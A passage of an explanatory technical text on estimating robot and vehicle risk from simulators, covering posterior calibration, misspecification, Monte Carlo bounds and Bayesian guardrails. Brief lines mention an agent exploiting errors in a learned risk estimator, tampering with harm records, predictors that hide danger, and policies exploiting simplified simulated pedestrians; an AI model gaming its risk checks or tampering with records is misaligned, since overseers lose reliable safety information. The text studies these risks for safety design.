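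Among training pairs with the same summary x, the values of θ follow the posterior p(θ | x). A model gets the highest average log-probability by matching that distribution, so with enough simulations and a flexible enough model, q approaches the true posterior. The settings in step 1 may also come from another distribution that concentrates on plausible values, as long as the program corrects for the difference afterwards.

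On seven simulated tasks, the method usually gave the true parameter values more probability than approximate Bayesian computation did, though not for every parameter. Good estimates mattered most when the robot could not correct its push. A policy trained across a wide range of friction values worked well when an arm could adjust its pushes along the way, but a policy trained that way did badly when the arm had to slide a puck to a target with a single push. Training on the posterior gave better results on that task. The "real" trajectories in these experiments also came from the simulator, run with hidden parameter values, so the experiments did not test what happens when the simulator has the wrong form.

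### A damaged robot in the snow

BayesSim and similar methods typically estimate a handful of parameters. Yu and Liu estimated up to 39 in simulation and 13 on a real robot by replacing the bell curves with flow matching. In training, the program pairs each simulated parameter setting θ with a random point z from a standard bell curve and draws a straight line from z to θ. A neural network learns to predict the velocity along the line, θ − z, from a position on it and the trajectory that θ produced. To sample from the posterior, the program starts at a new random point and follows the predicted velocity, with the real trajectory as the input. Different starting points lead to different plausible settings, whose distribution can have almost any shape.

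The real robot was a four-wheeled Jackal with a broken front-left axle, which had to drive a figure of eight through snow, mud and wet grass. From two seconds of driving, the program estimated the masses of the body and wheels and the friction and damping of each wheel. The estimated damping of the front-left wheel was near zero, as one would expect of a wheel that spins freely, and the estimated friction averaged 0.4, which is plausible for snow. The rival methods did not identify the broken wheel. Nobody could measure the true values to check the estimates against them.

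The robot retrained its driving policy in the adjusted simulator as it went along. Each version made nine runs in each of three outdoor settings. A run counted as a success if the robot finished the course without rolling over or needing help.

| How the robot adapted | Successful outdoor runs |
|---|---|
| Real driving data only, no calibration of the simulator | 26% (7 of 27) |
| Single best fit from an evolution strategy | 44% (12 of 27) |
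| BayesSim-style posterior, plus a partial correction for structural error | 48% (13 of 27) |
| Flow matching, parameters only | 52% (14 of 27) |
| Flow matching, parameters plus a full correction | 70% (19 of 27) |

The middle three rows differ by only two runs, so the test gives no real evidence that a full posterior beats a single best fit. Calibrating the simulator by any method seems to have helped. The correction in the last row brought the largest further gain, five runs out of 27. It adds a learned term to the simulator's prediction and adjusts the robot's map of the terrain. The gain could be partly luck, but it suggests that much of the remaining gap was structural.

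### When the true value lies outside the assumed range

Bayes' rule gives zero probability to any value that the prior excludes. Suppose the designers had assumed that μ lies between 0.6 and 0.9 when it is actually 0.55. The posterior would concentrate just above 0.6, and further tests would narrow it but never move it below 0.6. Every value in the posterior would imply that holding is safe, when holding actually ends in a collision.

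*Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (Kamaras, Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2025) describes a rule, EDGE, that uses the pile-up to decide when to widen the range. BayesSim normally runs in several rounds, each drawing new settings from the latest posterior. EDGE checks the posterior after each round. If more than about half a per cent of the probability lies close to one end of the range, EDGE extends that end by a fifth of the range's width, up to a fixed physical limit.

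Starting with the widest possible range would avoid the problem, but many runs would produce no usable data. For example, simulated materials collapse if they are too soft. In a standard test model of predators and prey, a wider range led to more failed simulations and less reliable estimates. Excluding the true values of two of the model's four parameters also worsened the estimates of the other two.

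The team tested EDGE on a robot arm that flicks a silicone strip at a stack of cubes to knock off the top one. They made four strips with different lengths and stiffnesses, recorded one real swing of each, estimated both properties from the video, and trained policies on the resulting posteriors. In 160 real runs, these policies did better or moved more steadily than policies trained on the original range for three of the four strips. They did worse on the fourth strip, which the original range had already covered well.

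EDGE can widen a parameter's range when the range is not the problem. The longest strip measured 290 mm, within the assumed maximum of 305 mm, but the posterior suggested a length beyond the maximum, so EDGE extended the range. The extra length may have compensated for another error in the simulator. In policy training, for example, the simulated strips had a density of 50 to 100 kg/m³, whereas the sizes and masses of the real strips imply nearly 1,000 kg/m³. A posterior that piles up at the edge of the range can therefore be a symptom of structural error in the simulator, and widening the range can hide that error.

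### Different parameters, same data

A parameter is identifiable if the data can, in principle, determine its value, which is often not the case. In Ramos and colleagues' cart-pole task, a light, long pole and a heavy, short one could produce the same motion, so the posterior had several peaks. *A Distributional Treatment of Real2Sim2Real for Object-Centric Agent Adaptation* (Kamaras and Ramamoorthy, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with the silicone strips. Its method could distinguish the strips' stiffnesses from video but struggled with their lengths, which can be measured directly with a ruler.

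This does no harm if the competing explanations predict the same outcome for every action the agent might take. In the strip experiment, policies trained on different estimates earned similar rewards over 96 real runs. It becomes dangerous when the explanations predict different outcomes for a new action, because the old data can't show which prediction is right.

Suppose the braking simulator has a second parameter. On wet roads tyres grip less at higher speeds, so let the friction coefficient be μ₀ − bv, where v is the speed in m/s. Here are the stopping distances for two settings:

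| Speed at start of braking | μ₀ = 0.65, b = 0 | μ₀ = 0.75, b = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.96 m | 1.97 m |
| 7 m/s | 3.84 m | 4.12 m |
| 10 m/s | 7.84 m | 9.41 m |

Both settings fit the four test stops from 5 m/s equally well. But if the vehicle holds its speed at 10 m/s and has only 9 m left to brake, it stops in time under the first setting and crashes under the second. A Bayesian estimate of both parameters would give a posterior spread over many pairs of μ₀ and b, so the program would have to treat the outcome of the vehicle holding its speed as uncertain. A least-squares fit would return a single pair, determined largely by noise.

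Engineers can reduce the ambiguity by measuring some parameters separately. In *ASBI*, Kim and Matsubara (2025) fitted a simulator to beads and gravel after measuring each material's density, which they kept fixed. This left fewer ways for errors to cancel. Otherwise, engineers need data from tests in which the competing settings produce different results, such as a stop from 10 m/s.

### A confident posterior that is wrong

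Now suppose the real road follows the second column, but the simulator has no parameter b, only a constant μ. Test stops from 5 m/s average about 1.97 m, so the posterior for μ centres on 0.65. After 400 stops its standard deviation is 0.005, and the critical value of 0.57 lies about 16 standard deviations below the mean. The simulator therefore predicts almost no risk from holding. In reality the vehicle needs 9.4 m to stop and has only 9 m, so it hits the obstacle.

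O'Hagan's fitted machine had the same fault, and its constant converged on the wrong value as data accumulated. The likelihood treats every difference between simulator and reality as random measurement error, which averages out over many tests. The missing effect of speed is the same in every test from 5 m/s, so it never averages out. The spread of the posterior measures how precisely the data determine μ if the simulator has the right form, but doesn't account for the possibility that the form is wrong.

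Kim and Matsubara assume that their simulator and the real world have identical dynamics, though they acknowledge that this is often unrealistic and can bias the estimates. Yu and Liu drop the assumption and estimate a correction along with the parameters. This brings back the problem of identifiability, because low friction with a small correction may fit a short recording as well as higher friction with a larger correction. Yu and Liu therefore advise judging the estimates together with how well the robot then drives, rather than treating them as measurements of physical properties.

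One stop from 10 m/s would reveal the braking simulator's missing parameter more effectively than another hundred stops from 5 m/s, which would add no information about it. From 10 m/s, the simulator predicts a stopping distance of 7.8 m, but the vehicle would take about 9.4 m, a difference of five times the usual measurement error.

### Choosing an informative test

ASBI, Kim and Matsubara's method, chooses its own tests. It extends the BayesSim procedure by training the model on simulations of many different actions, so that the model's output depends on the action a as well as on the data. It then scores each available action by its information gain, which is the average over simulated runs of

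log [ q(θ | x, a) / p(θ) ]

An action's score measures how much the test raises the probability that the model assigns to the setting that produced the data. The robot carries out the action with the highest score, the posterior becomes the new prior, and the program repeats the process.

The paper illustrates this with a toy simulator that outputs θ₁e³⁻ᵃ + θ₂a plus noise for an action a. Repeating the same action would never separate the two unknowns, θ₁ and θ₂, because every test would give the same equation. ASBI first chose a = 5, where θ₂ dominates the output, and then values near 0, where θ₁ dominates.

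A real robot arm poured beads or gravel from a bucket while a depth camera recorded the pile. The program could vary the bucket's height, position and speed, and estimated eight parameters from four pours. The overlap between the simulated and real piles rose by about 26 per cent for beads and 61 per cent for gravel. When the robot chose its pours at random, the final overlap was 24 per cent lower for beads and 13 per cent lower for gravel. The team measured the overlap on a pour with mid-range settings, so they did not test how well the fitted simulator would predict a very different action.

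In another experiment, run only in simulation, the program had to estimate a box's density and friction by sliding a second box into it. Too gentle a push didn't move the box and provided little information, while too hard a push knocked it off the table and lost the measurement. ASBI started at about 5.3 m/s, then increased the speed to 8.2 m/s for a heavy box on a rough table and reduced it to 2.7 m/s for a light box on a slippery one.

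### When the informative test is the dangerous one

When a box falls off a simulated table, the only loss is one measurement. The information gain has no term for harm, so the method avoids such falls only because they yield little information. It would choose a crash if the crash were informative. For example, the best test of how the vehicle brakes from 10 m/s is a stop from 10 m/s or faster, but in front of a real obstacle that test is also the most likely to end in a collision.

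Designers could test only actions that the simulator rates as safe, but that rating depends on the parameters they are trying to estimate. A simulator with a constant μ fitted to 400 stops from 5 m/s would rate the manoeuvre that causes the crash as safe.

The best solution is to make the test harmless. The designers can test the stop from 10 m/s on an empty stretch of road, where a long stopping distance does no harm. This works only if the empty stretch has the same surface as the one with the obstacle, and if the danger comes from something they can remove.

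If they can't remove the danger, they can increase the speed in steps, testing at 5 m/s, then 6, then 7, and updating the posterior after each test. Slower stops are less informative, however. With the measurement errors above, it would take about 30 stops from 7 m/s to distinguish the two columns of the table as clearly as one stop from 10 m/s. This method also only works if grip changes gradually with speed. If the tyres suddenly begin to slide on a film of water at 8 m/s, tests at 7 m/s would not reveal it.

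A third option is to estimate the parameters from data collected during ordinary operation. Yu and Liu's robot compares its recent motion with normal motion and recalibrates the simulator only when it detects a difference. It detected the broken axle in every recorded real run, but it must drive in the damaged state for a couple of seconds to collect enough data. That delay is acceptable for a robot moving slowly through snow, but a car using this method would already be on ice before detecting it. The detector can also miss changes that develop slowly.

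Some actions do irreversible damage even when a test of them succeeds. Heiden and colleagues point out that cutting destroys the object, so a robot can't practise a cut and then make the same cut for real. They fitted their simulator to forces measured on a knife as a robot arm cut real fruit, and used it to find slicing motions that needed over 40 per cent less force on average than pressing straight down. Anyone who uses such a simulator to plan a new cut must assume that the next object resembles the ones already cut. That assumption is reasonable for apples from the same crate, but much less so for diseased tissue, whose properties are often unknown and vary from place to place.

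## Turning simulated runs into a risk figure

To get a risk figure from the posterior, a program can try the proposed action under many parameter settings and count how often the constraint breaks. This is a Monte Carlo estimate:

1. Draw a parameter setting θ from the posterior.
2. Draw the random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, for every step of the rollout.
3. Simulate the proposed action from the present state, followed by the agent's policy, up to the horizon.
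4. Record whether the rollout broke the constraint.
5. Repeat N times and divide the number of violations by N.

The four test stops gave the braking vehicle's designers a posterior for μ with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the vehicle holds its speed for 0.1 s before braking, it has 9 m left to stop. A program that used only the mean would predict a stop in 7.8 m and classify the delay as safe. If the program instead draws μ from the posterior, the vehicle crashes whenever μ is below about 0.566, which happens in 4.7 per cent of draws. In 1,000 runs, that would be about 47 crashes, give or take 7. Braking at once has a collision risk of about 0.25 per cent.

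### Chance and ignorance

Let r(θ) be the share of runs that fail under parameter setting θ when only the disturbances vary. The Monte Carlo risk figure is the average of r(θ) over the posterior.

The same average risk can come from an unknown parameter or from random failures. In the braking example, r(θ) is either 0 or 1, and 4.7 per cent is the probability that the road is too slippery. If the designers knew μ exactly, but the brakes responded late at random and caused a crash in 4.7 per cent of attempts, the average would be the same. More test stops would help only in the first case, where μ is unknown.

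The two cases also differ when the vehicle repeats the manoeuvre. Over 100 attempts on the same road, the chance of at least one crash is still 4.7 per cent in the first case, because either every attempt succeeds or none does, but it rises to about 99 per cent in the second. The average risk is the same in both cases, even though a company with 100 vehicles on that road would face a small chance of losing all of them in the first case and the near-certainty of losing a few in the second.

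To separate uncertainty about the parameters from randomness between runs, the program needs two loops. The outer loop draws parameter settings, and the inner loop runs each setting many times to estimate its risk, r(θ). With 200 settings and 300 runs of each, that makes 60,000 runs. Estimating only the average risk across settings requires just one run per setting, which is one reason to report the average alone.

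More computing reduces the error from simulating a finite number of runs, but it does not reduce either kind of uncertainty. Li and Bastani separate this error from randomness in the world. Their ε is the probability that real disturbances push the robot out of its predicted tube, and their δ is the probability that the simulated runs were unrepresentative.

### How many runs

If the simulated risk is p, the estimate from N runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For small p, keeping that error to a tenth of p takes about 100/p runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule in powers of ten, where estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. At this precision, estimating the risk of holding takes about 2,000 runs, and estimating a risk of one in a million takes 100 million.

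With far fewer runs than a rare failure requires, the estimated probability is usually zero. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) repeated a Monte Carlo estimate 30 times at each of several sample sizes for a structure with a failure probability of about 1.5 in 100,000. At the small sample sizes, most of the estimates were exactly zero. For this structure, about 86 per cent of estimates based on 10,000 runs would be zero.

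Even if no simulated run ends in a violation, the runs give an upper bound on the risk. If the risk per run were p, the chance of N runs without a violation would be (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 1 per cent and N = 300, this is about 4.9 per cent, so 300 runs without a violation bound the simulated risk below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In general, the 95 per cent bound is close to 3/N.

| Independent runs, no violations | Upper bound on simulated risk (95% confidence) |
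|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A single violation in 300 runs raises the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk from about 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent takes comparatively few more runs, about 690 clean runs instead of 300 for the same 1 per cent bound.

Blum and colleagues' corridor robot had time for about 30 rollouts per decision. Even if it had used them all on one action, it could have shown at best that the action's risk was below about 10 per cent.

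The 3/N rule also requires the designers to fix the question before they see the runs. Li and Bastani's shield fits its boxes to the simulated states afterwards, so its guarantee has to hold for any box it might have chosen. For a state with n variables, their formula requires

N ≥ [n log(2eN/n) + log(4/δ)] / ε²

where e is about 2.718. For the cart-pole, which has four state variables, an ε of 1 per cent and a δ of 5 per cent require about 590,000 runs. Their experiments used 1,500, for which the formula guarantees an ε of only about 15 per cent at each time step. The robust shield did keep the robot safe in every test, but with 50 scenarios and three random seeds, even 150 clean runs only bound the risk below about 2 per cent.

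### Rare failures

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by drawing θ and the disturbances from a distribution q that makes failures more common than they are under the proper distribution p. To correct for this, it weights each failure by p/q, so failures that are more likely under q than under p count for less.

Plain sampling needs about 40,000 runs to estimate the 0.25 per cent risk of braking at once to within a tenth of its value. If the program instead draws μ from a bell curve of the same width centred on 0.51 rather than 0.65, about half the runs crash. A crash at μ = 0.50 then counts as 0.011 of a crash, because the new distribution produces that value about 90 times as often as the original. The weighted estimate is still correct on average, and about 320 runs give the same precision.

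Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, tested the method on a simulated car braking behind another. A simple model, which assumed the car could decelerate at 8 m/s², had supplied a set of supposedly safe starting conditions. In the test simulator the car could decelerate at only 3 m/s², so some of those starts ended in collisions. The program first estimated roughly where the failures lay, then drew some samples from that region and the rest from the ordinary distribution. As the number of samples N grew, the gap between its upper bound and the true failure probability shrank at a rate of about 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for plain counting.

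That advantage does not extend to certifying tiny risks. Their bound includes a term that depends only on the number of runs N, the confidence level and the largest possible weight. With 95 per cent confidence and half the samples drawn from the ordinary distribution, this term alone is about 17/N. Certifying a risk below one in a million would therefore take at least 17 million runs, whereas plain counting needs 3 million if the bad outcome occurs in none of them.

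Importance sampling can also mislead when q misses some kinds of failure. If the program concentrates on slippery roads, it may hardly ever simulate a brake failure, and its estimate will look precise but be too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare harmful outputs, calls this under-coverage. When a neglected failure turns up, its weight can be so large that it dominates the estimate. Long rollouts make good coverage harder. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, say that earlier versions of importance sampling do not scale to long horizons and large state spaces, and they let the sampling distribution depend on the current state.

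Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. Suppose a collision with a moving obstacle has a probability of one in a million. The program first estimates how often the vehicle comes within, say, 5 m of the obstacle, then how often the runs that got that close come within 3 m, and so on down to contact. The product of these probabilities is the collision risk. Between stages, the program in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) discards the runs that did not get close enough, replaces them with copies of the ones that did, and re-simulates the later part of each copy. If each of six stages has a probability of one in ten, 1,000 runs per stage give an error of about 23 per cent at best. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs to do as well.

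The adaptive method in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines the two ideas. It accurately estimated failure probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000 using only a few rounds of fairly small samples, and its advantage over two other methods grew as the failures became rarer.

An adaptive search can also look for the worst outcome without estimating its probability. In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) fitted a Gaussian process to the tests simulated so far, then chose the next test based on both how bad the predicted outcome was and how uncertain the prediction was. They used the search on a four-legged robot's walking controller, and repeated searches found consistent worst-case values. The search is guaranteed to nearly find the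 worst average outcome if the outcome varies smoothly with the test settings and the engineers know a limit on how sharply it can change. It cannot supply a risk figure, because the conditions in the worst test may almost never occur.

### Average, quantile or worst case

Once the program has r(θ) for many plausible settings, the designers need a rule for combining the values. The obvious rule is to average r(θ) over the posterior and refuse the action if the average exceeds a threshold. A second is to use a high quantile, such as the 95 per cent quantile, which leaves out the most dangerous 5 per cent of settings and takes the highest risk among the rest. A third, the worst-case rule, is to use the highest r(θ) in a set of settings that the designers consider plausible.

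| Rule | Risk of holding | Risk of braking at once |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 4.7% | 0.25% |
| 95% quantile | 0 | 0 |
| 99% quantile | 100% | 0 |
| Worst case, μ from 0.55 to 0.75 | 100% | 0 |
| Worst case, μ from 0.50 to 0.80 | 100% | 100% |

With a threshold of 1 per cent, three of the five versions allow braking and forbid holding. The 95 per cent quantile allows both, because the dangerous settings make up slightly less than the 5 per cent it leaves out. The last version forbids both. A worst case over a whole bell curve would forbid everything, because the curve has no lower limit, so the designers have to choose a cut-off.

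The average is the natural choice if all violations are equally bad and the posterior is trustworthy, because it is then the probability of harm. The stricter rules are useful when the designers doubt the posterior, or when one mistaken value of μ would affect a whole fleet. The two approaches can also be combined, by averaging over what might happen while being strict about what a safety rule might mean. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that a guardrail, an AI system that vets another system's actions, should estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule.

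None of these rules helps if the simulator has the wrong form. In the earlier example where grip falls with speed, all three rules would allow holding after 400 test stops, and the real vehicle would crash.

### Bounds on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, studied when a worst-case rule over plausible models gives a guarantee. They assume that one of the candidate models of the world is correct, but that we don't know which. Averaging the models' predictions fails if the correct model is in the minority. Using the prediction of whichever model forecasts the most harm is always safe, but may stop the agent from doing anything. The compromise is to use the most harmful prediction among only the models that are still plausible given the data.

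Their first result covers independent observations from a fixed distribution. For each proposed action, the guardrail finds the theory with the highest value of

posterior probability × predicted probability of harm

and uses that theory's harm prediction. After enough data, this prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The reason is that the true theory eventually has the highest posterior of all. Any other theory can then achieve a higher product only by predicting more harm. The theorem does not say how much data is enough, so nobody using the guardrail would know when the guarantee had begun.

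An agent's observations usually depend on its own earlier actions, and the second result allows for this. Under Bayesian updating, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ × (prior of the true theory), the true theory always stays in this set with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest harm prediction in the set is an upper bound on the true probability of harm, so the same 1 − δ guarantee covers every action the agent ever considers.

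Suppose the vehicle's designers allow nine values of μ, from 0.40 to 0.80 in steps of 0.05, and give each a prior of 1/9. For a 95 per cent guarantee, α must be below 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. With the posterior from the four test stops, the plausible set runs from 0.55 to 0.75, and the guardrail blocks holding but allows immediate braking. For a 99 per cent guarantee, α must be below 0.0011. This adds μ = 0.50 to the set, and the guardrail blocks braking too.

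The theorem's main assumption is that the true theory is on the list. If the real μ is 0.53, or if grip falls with speed, no theory on the list is exactly right and the theorem's guarantee does not apply. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory but leaves each theory with a smaller prior. The designers then need a smaller α, which lets in more of the alarming theories.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Each action's reward depends on the action's features and on one of 1,024 hidden settings. An episode lasts 25 steps unless a reward exceeds a certain level, in which case the agent "dies" and the episode ends. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α near 1, the agent died often. At intermediate values, the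 guardrail did about as well as averaging over the posterior.

With 1,024 equally likely settings, a 95 per cent guarantee requires an α below about 1 in 20,000, which is at the overcautious end of the range. The test also favoured averaging, because the program drew each hidden setting from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, which guaranteed a correct posterior. With a real simulator, the reason for caution is that the prior may be wrong.

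A theory that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when somebody records harm fit the data equally well until the first time the records are wrong. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to do so.

The bounds also assume that someone can compute the posterior, which is rarely possible for a rich set of theories. In a forum post also called *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), one of the paper's co-authors agreed that obtaining such an oracle is the hard part. The paper lists other open problems, including the risk that an agent learns to exploit errors in a learned risk estimator.

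Later work still depends on the prior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that always considers it possible that an event it has not yet seen will bring the worst possible reward from then on. This makes it wary of anything new, but its performance guarantee again depends on the prior weight of the true environment. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee relative to the Bayesian posterior instead of the true world. It leaves open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. The paper addresses predictors that systematically hide danger, and it excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing, which are the main worry for a simulator.

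### A budget for the whole task

Even a 0.1 per cent risk per action grows to about 63 per cent over 1,000 independent actions, about the same as in the earlier example of 100 decisions at 1 per cent each. Risk also accumulated in the toy problem, where the agent often died with a threshold of 10 per cent per action, even when its guardrail used the true risks. Twenty-five actions at exactly that threshold would kill the agent in about 93 per cent of episodes.

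Designers should therefore start from the risk they can accept for the whole task, then set a threshold for each action so that the thresholds add up to no more than that total. For a trip with 1,000 actions and an acceptable total risk of 1 per cent, equal thresholds would be 1 in 100,000 each. The program would need about 300,000 simulated runs without a failure to show, by counting failures alone, that one action is within its threshold.

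Splitting the allowed risk equally among actions requires knowing how many actions there will be. For a task with no fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest shrinking the allowance at each step so that the total stays finite. If the allowances fall in proportion to the inverse square of the step number and add up to 1 per cent, the thousandth action is allowed a risk of only about six in a billion, although it may be no more dangerous than the first.

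The program can make better use of the risk budget by subtracting the estimated risk of each action as the agent takes it. Harmless actions then use almost none of the budget, which leaves more for the few risky ones. The program must keep enough in reserve for the backup policy. It must also avoid counting the same crash repeatedly, because a vehicle that looks two seconds ahead every tenth of a second can include one future collision in 20 successive estimates.

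Adding up the risks of separate actions overstates the total when they all depend on the same unknown. For 100 holds on the same road, the sum is 470 per cent, but the actual risk is 4.7 per cent because μ is the same each time. The designers can instead account for the uncertainty in μ once. They could allocate half of a 1 per cent risk budget to the possibility that μ is below 0.52, which has a probability of about 0.5 per cent, and require every action to be safe for all higher values. They would divide the other half among the actions to cover random disturbances. Immediate braking from 10 m passes this test throughout the trip, and holding fails it.

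Refusing an action can be risky too. Braking at once has a 0.25 per cent risk under the full posterior, so if the limit is 1 in 100,000 per decision, both braking and holding exceed it. It is then more useful to compare the action's risk with the fallback's. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' guardrail does this by measuring how much an answer raises the odds of harm compared with withholding it. Holding gives the vehicle one more camera image but makes a collision about 19 times as likely as braking does.

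## Why simulators are wrong and how their errors grow

So far, the braking simulator has had perfect sensors, an exact formula for the stopping distance and, in most examples, brakes that engage instantly. Real simulators have errors in all three. The harm an error does depends partly on the length of the rollout and partly on how the agent uses the result. An agent that searches for the safest-looking action tends to choose one that looks safe only because the simulator is wrong about it.

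### Where the errors come from

Most sources of error can produce both parameter error and structural error.

| Source | Example of parameter error | Example of structural error |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Friction coefficient set too high | Objects that never bend or bounce |
| Motors and delays | Wrong motor strength | Brakes that engage instantly |
| Sensing | Too little camera noise | A depth camera that never loses the edges of objects |
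| Numerical integration | None | Time steps that are too long |
| Wear | Friction measured when the tyres were new | Gears that never work loose |
| People and other agents | Wrong average walking speed | Pedestrians who never react to the vehicle |

Collisions happen over distances and times too small for most robots' sensors to record, so simulators replace them with simplified rules that usually treat objects as perfectly rigid. *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous, Inelastic, Frictional Impacts* (2021) warns that seemingly minor differences between these rules can produce very different predictions from the same starting state. Often, none of the rules matches what really happens.

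In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared three popular simulators with 550 recorded tosses of an acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They fitted each simulator's friction, stiffness and damping to the recordings. A tilt test put the real friction coefficient at 0.18, but the best-fitting values were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. MuJoCo's value was the closest to the real one, but the simulator's predicted positions were off by 25 per cent of the cube's width on average, compared with about 14 per cent for Drake and 15 per cent for Bullet. The fitted friction values probably compensated for errors elsewhere in each contact model. Even after fitting, the simulators generally failed to reproduce the cube's bounce.

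Simulated motors usually deliver the commanded force at once. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) lists some ways real motors differ: their gears have play, static friction holds a joint still until the force is large enough, and they respond late. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) adds that simulators often underestimate friction, so a policy trained in one may send commands too weak to get the real robot moving. A low battery has a similar effect, because a motor's maximum force falls with the voltage. Aljalbout and colleagues say that simulators rarely model batteries.

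Delays are easy to miss because many simulators advance the physics only after the policy has returned an action (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). Simulated time stands still while the policy computes, but a real robot keeps moving. To study the effect, researchers have to add the delay artificially. In the simulated tests of *Homeward* (2026), the success rates of robot-arm policies fell by between 15 and 48 percentage points when the images and joint positions they received were 0.25 s old.

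A simulator can also give the agent its exact position, which no real sensor can. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, needed a wheeled robot to stop within 20 cm of a goal. Its wheel and motion sensors misjudged its position by about 40 cm on average, so the team added a laser scanner, which reduced the error to about 7 cm. For the braking vehicle, overestimating the distance to the obstacle by 0.5 m would raise the risk of holding its speed from 4.7 to about 16 per cent. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that many simulators that include sensor noise model it as a bell curve of fixed width. A real depth camera's errors depend on distance, and it loses whole patches of the image at the edges of objects.

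Simulators compute motion in short steps, which introduces numerical errors. Suppose a program updates the vehicle's speed every 0.1 s and assumes the vehicle travels at the new, lower speed for the whole step. When μ is 0.55, the program computes a stopping distance of 8.8 m, but the true distance is 9.3 m. Holding leaves 9 m to stop in, so the program wrongly allows it. With steps of 0.01 s, the error shrinks to about 5 cm. Designers can detect this kind of error without real data by rerunning the program with shorter steps.

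Other numerical errors are harder to find. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that put a can in a basket, after which the can shot out at 22 m/s. The physics engine, PhysX, had wrongly detected an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall, and it pushed the two apart within a single 4 ms step. The cause was a fixed threshold in the engine's collision detection, which mishandled very small surfaces. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, glitches of this kind occurred in 40 of one policy's 44 failures.

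Limiting how fast the engine separates objects turned some of these failures into successes. But in new attempts at one task, the success rate fell from 87.5 to 50 per cent with the limit in place. Correcting the threshold worked better. The policy then succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, up from 89, with no glitches.

An accurate simulator goes out of date as the real machine wears. A friction coefficient measured on new tyres becomes a parameter error as the tyres wear down, and worn gears develop play that many simulators cannot represent. People also respond to what the agent does, as the two robots did when they kept sidestepping into each other. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulated people typically have predefined movements and a few basic reactions, and a policy could exploit these simplifications. For example, if simulated pedestrians always jump out of the way, a vehicle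 trained among them does not need to learn to slow down.

### A missing tenth of a second

Suppose the vehicle's brakes take 0.1 s to engage but engage instantly in the simulator. The designers have not noticed, because they measured their four test stops from the start of the skid marks, when the brakes had already engaged. The delay therefore did not bias their posterior for μ, which has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

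If the vehicle holds its speed for 0.1 s, it is 9 m from the obstacle when it gives the command to brake. It travels another metre before the brakes engage, which leaves 8 m. Stopping in that distance requires a μ of at least 0.637. In the simulator, which omits this delay, a μ of 0.566 is enough, and the risk of holding is 4.7 per cent. With the delay, that risk is about 40 per cent. The delay also raises the risk of braking at once from 0.25 to 4.7 per cent.

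More friction data would not reveal the problem, because skid marks contain no information about what happens before the skid begins. Suppose μ is really 0.62. After 400 test stops, the simulator would predict a stop in 8.2 m and put the risk of holding at practically zero. The real vehicle would need 9.2 m and hit the obstacle.

If the designers had measured from the command to brake, the fitted μ would have absorbed the delay, as in an earlier example, and been about 0.50 instead of 0.62. The simulator would then have predicted a stopping distance of 10.2 m from 10 m/s, a metre too long, and ruled out both holding and immediate braking. Omitting the delay can therefore make a simulator underestimate or overestimate risk, depending on how the designers collect their data.

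The remedy in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* is to measure the delay between a sensor reading and the resulting action on the real robot and reproduce that delay in the simulator.

### The simulation lemma

Even a small error at each step can make a long rollout unreliable. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how unreliable it can be.

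The lemma measures the error at each step by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event at the next step. If the real brakes have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step, and the simulator is accurate except that its brakes never fail, the distance is 0.001. Let ε be an upper limit on this distance in every state.

The proof uses a technique called coupling, which links a real run and a simulated run as closely as possible:

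1. Both runs start in the same state and follow the same policy, so they take the same action.
2. The real and simulated distributions over next states overlap by at least 1 − ε. The two runs can therefore share their random draws so that they reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε, while each still follows its own distribution.
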